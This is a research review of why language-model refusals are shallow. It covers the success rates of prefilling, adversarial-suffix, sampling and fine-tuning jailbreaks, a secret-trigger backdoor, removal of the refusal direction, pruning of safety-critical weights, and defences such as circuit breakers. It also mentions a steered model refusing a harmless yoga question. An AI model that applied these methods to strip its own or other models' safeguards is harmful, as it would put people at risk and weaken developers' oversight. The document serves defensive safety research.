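The augmented model diverged much further from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers than the original model had. It lost little usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these six tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the most obvious risk of extra refusal training.

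### Results on the four attacks

The table shows attack success rates for the original and augmented models. The last three rows cover ordinary training that weakens refusals as a side effect, rather than deliberate attacks.

| Attack | Original | Augmented | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
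| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| Suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning for identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning with a secret trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 12% |
| Training on conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 91% |
| Training on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 75% |
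| Training on school maths | 3.3% | 0.9% | 73% |

Every rate in the table fell, which supports the weakest version of the explanation, that shallow alignment contributes to each attack. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Qi and colleagues claimed only that deeper alignment "can often meaningfully improve robustness against some common exploits", and the table supports that claim.

A single main cause should produce a more even pattern. In the earlier two-factor example, attacks change only P(start) and deeper alignment lowers only P(continue), so each attack's success rate on a single answer falls by the same factor. The success rate of five-token prefilling is a fairly direct measure of P(continue), and it fell fifteenfold. If the other success rates had fallen by as much, the suffix attack on HEx-PHI would have succeeded on 2.4% of requests and fine-tuning on harmful examples on 5.9%.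 The actual rates were about eight and nine times as high, respectively.

The sampling attack keeps the worst of 49 answers, so its results need to be converted to a risk per answer. If every answer carried the same risk, the HEx-PHI figures would correspond to 1.6% per answer before the extra training and 0.24% after it, a nearly sevenfold fall. On MaliciousInstruct, the risk would fall about 180-fold, from 3.7% to 0.02%. Recovery after a harmful opening can't account for so large a fall unless the model recovers far better on MaliciousInstruct requests than on HEx-PHI ones, so the extra training probably also made harmful openings rarer.

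### Why some attacks weakened more than others

Deeper alignment weakened the deliberate attacks most when the attacker controlled the least beyond the opening of the response. Against prefilling, the model can use everything it has learned about returning to a refusal after a harmful start. A suffix may suppress the later refusal as well as the initial one, and fine-tuning on harmful answers trains the model to continue at exactly the positions where it had learned to stop.

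However, ranking the attacks by their similarity to the new training data would give much the same order. A safety recovery example is essentially a prefilling attack followed by the right response. The harmful openings in the test came from a different model and answered different requests, so the augmented model hadn't memorised them, but it had been trained on the same task. Its success against prefilling shows that training can fix this weakness. The suffix and sampling results are better evidence that the weakness matters to other attacks, because the training data contained no suffixes and no sampled answers that had gone wrong.

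In Qi and colleagues' tests, safety recovery training reduced the success rate of an attack that presents requests as computer code by 35%, almost as much as the 38% reduction for fine-tuning on harmful examples. Shallow alignment doesn't obviously explain the code attack, so the 38% reduction isn't much evidence that shallow alignment is the main reason harmful fine-tuning works. Two other attacks outside the original four left little room for improvement. A set of jailbreak prompts shared on the internet succeeded 4% of the time before the training and never after it, and a method that has the model converse in an imaginary cipher had never worked.

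The 12% fall for the secret trigger may not be a real improvement. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of fine-tuning, this attack succeeded 83.6% of the time on the augmented model and 80.5% on the original. The attack's training data also includes refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so the model can keep returning to a refusal after a harmful start when the trigger is absent and learn not to when it is present.

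When fine-tuning on harmful examples started gradually, the augmented model still did better than the original, with an attack success rate of 51.5% against 89.4%. But these rates were measured at the end of fine-tuning, after 25 passes over the data, and the original model had already reached 87.9% after six steps. Measurements of the augmented model during fine-tuning would show whether its rate had levelled off near 55% or was still rising. If it was still rising, deeper alignment would only have delayed the loss of refusals.

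Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the augmented model with their constrained objective and a gradual start, and found no consistent benefit from combining the two remedies. After training on harmful examples, the augmented model gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the original model under the same constraint. The combination did better against identity shifting (3.0% against 8.1%) and slightly worse against the secret trigger (12.7% against 10.9%). In two of the three attacks, then, nearly all the benefit came from protecting the opening tokens.

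Training on harmless tasks did far less damage to the augmented model, and the model still learned the tasks. It scored 52.4 on summarising conversations, against 51.7 for the original model after the same training. Summaries don't teach a model to continue harmful answers, so its ability to turn back from them may have survived. Alternatively, the augmentation may have made its opening refusals firm enough to survive.

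Reading the models' answers would help separate these explanations. If deeper alignment is what protects a model, it should often begin to comply and then stop, whereas a model with firmer opening refusals should refuse from the first word. Counting both kinds of answer under suffix and sampling attacks would show how much of the improvement came from models recovering after they had begun to comply.

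### Depth or just more safety training?

The augmented model also received 160 extra steps of training that included many ordinary refusals, so its robustness might come from further safety training of any kind rather than from deeper alignment. For prefilling, Qi and colleagues largely rule out this explanation by training several versions that differ only in the maximum length of the harmful openings.

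| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

All four trained versions were trained on the same mix of ordinary refusals and safety recovery examples. A five-token prefill almost never succeeded against the version trained only on openings of up to five tokens. But a 40-token prefill succeeded against it about nine times as often as against the version trained on openings of up to 100 tokens. Depth therefore made a large difference that extra refusal training can't explain.

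Training on openings of up to 25 tokens also halved the success rate of a 160-token prefill, so the model had learned something more general than how to respond at particular positions. But *Any-Depth Alignment* found that models trained this way still weaken as the harmful text gets longer.

The safety data didn't need to include ordinary refusals. When every safety example contained a harmful opening, the model still gave no harmful answers to plain requests, and a 160-token prefill succeeded only 5.2% of the time. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 48.7%, slightly below the augmented model's 49.5%. Qi and colleagues didn't report results for ordinary refusals alone, but Lyu and colleagues used them as a control, and prefilling still succeeded at least 75% of the time.

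All this evidence concerns harmful text in the answer. Qi and colleagues report only prefilling results for the versions with different training depths, so the comparison can't show whether depth also explains the improvement against suffix, sampling and fine-tuning attacks. Running those attacks on the five-token version would test this directly. If they succeeded about as rarely as they did against the augmented model, the improvement would be due to the extra safety training rather than its depth.

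### How far the test can be trusted

Every result for the augmented model comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2023. Lyu and colleagues have since reproduced the benefit against prefilling on newer models of similar size, but the uneven results for the other attacks still come only from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The attackers in these tests also made little use of knowledge about the defence. Qi and colleagues ran the suffix search afresh against the augmented model ten times and averaged the three most successful runs, so the remaining 18.4% already reflects some persistence. But they still searched only for suffixes that produce an affirmative opening. An attacker who knew that the model could begin to comply and then refuse might search for a suffix that also made the later refusal unlikely, or choose prefilled text from which this particular model rarely recovers.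 Qi and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks may defeat their methods, so the success rates in the table are best read as minimums.

A different problem biases the test against the explanation. Safety recovery training on 256 requests, added after the model was already aligned, may fall well short of what thorough deep alignment could achieve, so the remaining successes don't prove that the attacks have another cause. This argument is weaker for suffix attacks, because the augmented model already recovered from nearly all prefilled openings. If a suffix only produced a similar opening, it should have failed nearly as often as prefilling did.

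### Stronger suppression at every position

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, released in May 2026, describes a way to strengthen safety training at later tokens without using harmful openings. The method changes the order in which DPO uses its pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The researchers first had an unaligned model answer each request, then measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was already close to the safe one.

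They sorted about 7,400 training pairs from easy to hard and split them into three stages. Each stage started with its easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones, with about 71% available by the halfway point. After each stage, the current model replaced the starting model as the reference against which DPO measures change.

Replacing the reference model may explain the improvement on later tokens. In DPO, a common factor scales the gradient for every token, and it shrinks during training. A new reference resets this factor to one half, so training again adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens, including later ones that had barely changed.

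Mean suppression at tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Assuming natural logarithms, training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method. But total suppression across the first 128 tokens also roughly tripled, so the staged method strengthened safety training throughout the answer instead of shifting it towards the later tokens.

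The next table compares the two training methods. In the prefilling attack, the researchers supplied 20 harmful tokens.

| Model and training | Plain HEx-PHI requests | Prefilling | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO | 22.1% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, staged | 13.4% | 29.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO | 33.3% | 60.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, staged | 11.8% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
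| Yi-1.5-9B, ordinary DPO | 10.9% | 34.2% | 16.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, staged | 0.8% | 15.3% | 2.7% |

Both methods used the same pairs, so extra safety data can't explain the differences. But the staged models were safer in general, not just when an answer had begun harmfully. Harmful answers to plain requests fell by 39% to 93%, and in every model this was a larger proportional fall than for prefilling. The ordinary DPO models were unsafe to begin with because the researchers started from versions whose refusals had been removed, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused nearly all plain requests. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than Qi and colleagues' test on whether the ability to recover is what stops an attack.

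Suffix attacks lost between 56% and 84% of their success, more than prefilling did in two of the three models. Qi and colleagues found the opposite order, but here the researchers reused suffixes they had optimised against the original chat models. Suffixes optimised against the trained models would probably have succeeded more often. Two other attacks that did search for new suffixes also succeeded less often than before, as did one in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Average success across all five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The researchers didn't test attacks that change the sampling settings or fine-tune the model.

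The staged method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points compared with ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B also lost 3.2 points on a test of common-sense sentence completion, while the other two models gained slightly. Needless refusals stayed near zero on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Training at the weakest point

Lyu and colleagues took their method from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the inputs it currently handles worst. They insert the same harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal and score each point:

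score = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the likeliest refusal

The second average covers the tokens of whichever of four short refusals is most probable under the model. A high score marks a point where the model is much more likely to continue the harmful text than to refuse, and the researchers train it to refuse from the point with the highest score. That point can change as the model improves, and the training then targets the new one.

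This method worked against harmful text anywhere in the answer. It also appears to work well against suffix attacks. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the suffix attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rates of three attacks that automatically rewrite the prompt fell from between 0.5% and 7.5% to 1% or less.

The success rate of suffix attacks fell much more than it did for Qi and colleagues, which suggests that better training could stop many of the attacks that still worked on their augmented model. But the two studies used different requests, and safety examples made up half of the training weight for Lyu and colleagues, compared with a fifth for Qi and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues also compare the suffix results only with the untouched chat model, not with their plain-refusal control, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from learning to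 recover and how much from extra training on refusals.

### Moving the safety decision

The October 2026 paper *ShallowDefend* instead accepts that a short stretch of text will determine the rest of the answer. Its model assesses what the user wants, writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its final decision matches the known nature of the conversation and it also writes a reply. In the other, a separate classifier judges the reply, and the model may also choose to redirect the user safely.

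In the main experiments, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The table gives the average share of safe answers across five sets of these attacks, the share for one human-written set among them, and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Model | Safe, average | Safe, human-written attacks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
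| Llama-3.1-8B, decision rewarded | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reply judged | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, decision rewarded | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reply judged | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

The safety gains are large, but needless refusals at least doubled. Scores on six general tests barely changed, but those tests don't use the chat format, so they would miss many effects of safety training. In conversation, the Llama models' answers scored somewhat lower for quality, while the Qwen models' answers scored higher.

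The explicit decision provides most of the protection. When the researchers removed it from the Llama model and kept the assessment, safety fell on every set of attacks. Against human-written attacks, the model did worse than the original, which had no defence. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less. Assessing a request before answering therefore isn't enough unless the model also makes an explicit decision.

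These results don't show how well the method would resist the four attacks, and it may be vulnerable to prefilling. The paper's experiments show that overwriting the decision can make the reply less safe, although the paper claims that moving the decision removes the "single-point attack surface" created by shallow alignment. Anyone who can write the start of the model's output could supply a false assessment and a decision to comply. A company that controls the output can prevent this, but with open weights the decision becomes a new target for prefilling attacks.

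## Refusal in the model's representations and weights

A token-level explanation covers only what a model reads and writes. Other researchers have looked for the weakness inside the model, in its activations (also called hidden states) or in the weights that produce them. They trace failed refusals to a single direction in the activations, to a small share of the weights, or to a gap between recognising harm and refusing. These accounts could describe the same failure as shallow alignment at another level, though they appear to be competing explanations.

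### The refusal direction

At each layer, a chat model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues collected these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the turn markers between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and marker, they subtracted one average from the other:

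r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

Each r is a candidate for the refusal direction. They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals. It also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.

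Removing the direction from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. In two dimensions, if r̂ pointed along the first axis, the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues removed the direction in this way at every layer and at every token of the prompt and the answer. To add the direction, they added r at a single layer, again at every token.

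The experiments covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary instructions. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

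The team also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the direction, which has the same effect as removing that direction from the activations. For six of the models, the table shows how many of 159 HarmBench requests drew a harmful answer. The first column of results is for runs with each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
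|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble ones that models refuse.

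The Llama-2 results show that refusal depends on more than this direction. An edited model can't represent the direction, yet the edited 70B model still gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests when it had its system prompt. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, whereas Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference in results between the two model families.

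They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect. The direction might represent harm or danger, because they found it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* avoids some of this ambiguity in the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't.

### One direction or several

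Later work has found more than one direction that affects refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal directions form multidimensional cones. A cone contains infinitely many directions, and each of them can control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. But steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, in that the model refused more harmful requests but also refused needlessly more often. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of internal features that drive refusal, while other features, specific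 to each kind, shape its style. Removing a direction still left other components of refusal in place, which may partly explain why the edited Llama-2 models could still refuse.

The number of refusal directions doesn't determine how deep a model's alignment is. A model could have a dozen that all act on the first token of its answer, or one that can interrupt an answer at any point.

### Recognising harm without refusing

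Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for separate signals of harm and refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last turn marker before the answer. At each point, they averaged the activations separately for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

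Comparing these two groups can't separate harm from refusal, since the harmful instructions are also the refused ones, so the model's mistakes are more informative. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for harmless instructions that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last turn marker, this pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the turn markers lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

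The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one to harmless instructions could make Llama-3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To tell their effects apart, the team followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

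This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. In this test "No" means that the request is harmless, so the refusal direction seems to favour a negative reply whatever the reply means.

Attacks differ in which signal they affect. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal at the end of the instruction as a detector and tested it on prompts that had already bypassed a model's refusals. The table shows how many of these prompts the detector still classified as harmful.

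| Successful attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

A suffix usually leaves the harm signal in place but suppresses refusal, as the measurements of the refusal direction suggested. Persuasive rewording, however, often weakens the harm signal. In those cases, training the model to stop and refuse partway through an answer may not help much, because the harm signal may be too weak to trigger a refusal.

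Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful examples, after which it answered harmful instructions it hadn't seen in training. Its harm signal on those instructions barely changed, and they report a similar result for its representation of refusal. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* also kept most of its accuracy after harmful fine-tuning. These findings fit the study by Guo and colleagues, in which a refusal signal remained after fine-tuning but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

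The attack may have changed the model unusually little. The team got harmful answers for training by steering the same model away from refusal and recording what it wrote. Learning those answers probably required smaller changes than learning text from another source would have. An attack that changes the model more might damage the harm signal too.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked which weights safety depends on. Three of them, Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, later worked on the original shallow alignment paper. They scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and ignoring the sign:

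importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

One method scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. It computes one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then selects the weights that matter a lot for refusals but little for ordinary instructions.

Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero made nearly every attack on the 7B model succeed, including plain harmful requests. The model's average accuracy on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. Removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to make the model vulnerable to suffix and sampling attacks. Removing the highest-scoring safety weights without the comparison with ordinary instructions lowered accuracy to about 35%, because some of the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for general ability.

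They repeated the analysis with ranks. A weight matrix equals a sum of simple matrices that each write along a single direction, and each of these counts as one rank. Changing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one case, plain requests succeeded 71% of the time, suffix attacks 97% and sampling attacks 91%, while general accuracy stayed at 58%.

These success rates probably overstate the harm, because the study counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. The general accuracy scores make widespread nonsense less likely but don't rule it out.

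If fine-tuning removes refusals by overwriting these few weights, freezing them should protect the model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
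| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against the smallest fine-tuning attack but hardly at all against the larger ones. With 100 examples, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the old safety mechanism.

Protecting the first five tokens worked far better in the same model. Qi and colleagues' constrained objective cut the rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6% after training on 100 harmful examples. The two studies used different training data and measures of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. If fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing by changing many different weights, knowing which weights are safety-critical helps explain how the aligned model refuses but does little to predict how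 an attack will stop it. The common factor may be the change in the opening tokens.

### What safety training adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained small language models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with some text to perform it on. An input's safety depends on the combination, just as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is harmful. They first taught the models to follow instructions, then safety-trained them with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (training a model against unwanted answers).

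In the layers examined, safety training added a small update to the weights. The update's output lay along directions that the original weights hardly used, and it was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Unsafe inputs therefore produced distinctive activations. Scaling the update beyond its trained size made the supervised model more robust to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

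The researchers then built artificial versions of the two kinds of jailbreak in the earlier *Jailbroken* paper, along with an attack that optimises extra input vectors directly. Against a model trained with DPO, the jailbreaks' success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%. The stronger an attack was, the more the activations it produced resembled those of safe inputs. The safety update had little effect on successful attacks, so the model processed them as it would a safe request.

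The artificial language makes the results easy to interpret, but the distinction between shallow and deep refusal doesn't apply to these models, because safety training taught them to answer every unsafe input with a single special token. Jain and colleagues confirmed some of the findings in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing each base model with its chat version. Like the KL divergence curves, that comparison mixes the effects of safety training with those of learning to chat.

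### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy that acts on a model's activations. The method trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text, instead of teaching it to write a refusal.

The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful answers, training makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones. On ordinary conversations and refusals, it keeps the two as close as possible. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, the two losses are:

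harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

other text: ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Once they are perpendicular, the first loss has no further effect. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

The researchers often left the harmful request out of the training example and kept only the answer. Otherwise the model's existing refusal mechanism could respond to the request, and training would not act on the activations that matter after an attack has bypassed that mechanism.

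The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
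| Steering away from refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

The success rate of suffix attacks fell by 94% against Llama-3 and 87% against Mistral, nearly as much as that of prefilling attacks. One would expect similar drops if both attacks had a single main cause, but Qi and colleagues didn't find this pattern when they tested safety recovery examples. The two studies used different models and requests, though, and Zou and colleagues didn't test sampling or fine-tuning attacks.

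The last row shows that a model can avoid harmful answers even when its refusal signal fails. The attack in that row suppresses refusal inside the model, but it mostly failed against circuit breakers, which don't depend on refusal.

Circuit breakers had small side effects. Llama-3's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its refusals of real users' harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also tried stopping the answer whenever a classifier found signs of harm in the model's activations, without changing the activations themselves. The better of two classifiers cut average attack success on Llama-3 across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%, with about the same rate of needless refusals.

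The strongest robustness claim soon failed. In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models after a few simple changes to the attack that optimises input vectors. This attack feeds the model numbers that correspond to no real words, so nobody can carry it out through a chat window. Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks. But anyone with a copy of the weights can use it, and its success shows that these models could still produce harmful answers. Zou and colleagues also limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

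### Two levels or two causes

A model computes every token from its activations, so any attack that changes the opening of an answer must also change something inside the model. Finding that internal change counts against the token account only when the change would still cause harm if the opening stayed the same.

Let R stand for the state of the model before or after some internal change, and o for the opening of its answer. The probability of harm is:

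P(harm | R) = Σ P(o | R) × P(harm | o, R)

If the internal change makes harmful output more likely only by altering the opening, then the explanation based on the model's internals and the one based on its tokens describe the same causal chain at two levels. If the change makes harmful output more likely even after the same opening, it is a separate cause.

Kazdan and colleagues measured both factors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their fine-tuning results allow a rough calculation. The table treats every opening that isn't a refusal as equivalent to the agreeable one they supplied.

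| Harmful answers, calculated | Harmful data | Harmless-looking data, set 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11% | 11% |
| Only the openings change | 84% | 76% |
| Only the continuations change | 80% | 11% |
| Both change | 97% | 75% |

The harmless-looking data did all its damage by changing the opening of the response, so an explanation in terms of weights would describe the same cause as the explanation in terms of tokens, at a different level. The harmful data had two effects, and because either one alone would cause most of the harm, neither can be singled out as the real cause. Qi and colleagues' smaller attack on Llama-2 seems to have had only the effect on the opening, since keeping the refusal openings in place was enough to stop it.

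Circuit breakers change the model internally in a way that clearly acts after the opening. The training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%, even though the attacker supplies the same kind of harmful opening before and after it. Schwinn's attack probably acts after the opening too. It always works on these models, while supplying a harmful opening almost never does, so the attack must usually do more than produce such an opening.

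It is harder to tell whether the refusal direction affects only the opening of an answer. To save time, Arditi and colleagues chose it by its effect on the first token instead of generating full answers for each candidate. They measured the probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might simply block those tokens. The chosen direction therefore affects the opening by design, and the "No" answers in Zhao and colleagues' test also suggest an effect there. But in the main experiment, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from every token of the answer, which may also have weakened refusals later on.

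| Finding | Works through the opening? | Experiment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data | Yes | None for the models tested |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | Partly | The same measurements with only 100 examples |
| Adversarial suffixes | Partly, in one small model | Delete the suffix after the first few answer tokens |
| Removing the refusal direction | Probably | Restore the direction after the first few answer tokens |
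| Persuasion that weakens the harm signal | Unknown | Test whether a model trained to recover still does so |
| Removing safety-critical weights | Unknown | Supply a refusal opening to the damaged model |
| Attacks that evade the safety update | Yes in the artificial models, unknown in Llama | Supply a refusal opening during the attack |
| Circuit breakers | No | Sampling and fine-tuning attacks |
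| Optimised input vectors against circuit breakers | Probably not | Supply the resulting opening without the vectors |

Supplying a refusal opening would also help show how removing the refusal direction leads to harmful answers. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 16.4% of HEx-PHI requests after "I cannot". The version that Arditi and colleagues edited gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its system prompt. If supplying "I cannot" lowered the edited model's rate to about the base model's on the same requests, removing the direction would have worked mainly by changing the opening. If the rate stayed far higher, the edit would also have damaged the model's tendency to continue a refusal once it had begun.
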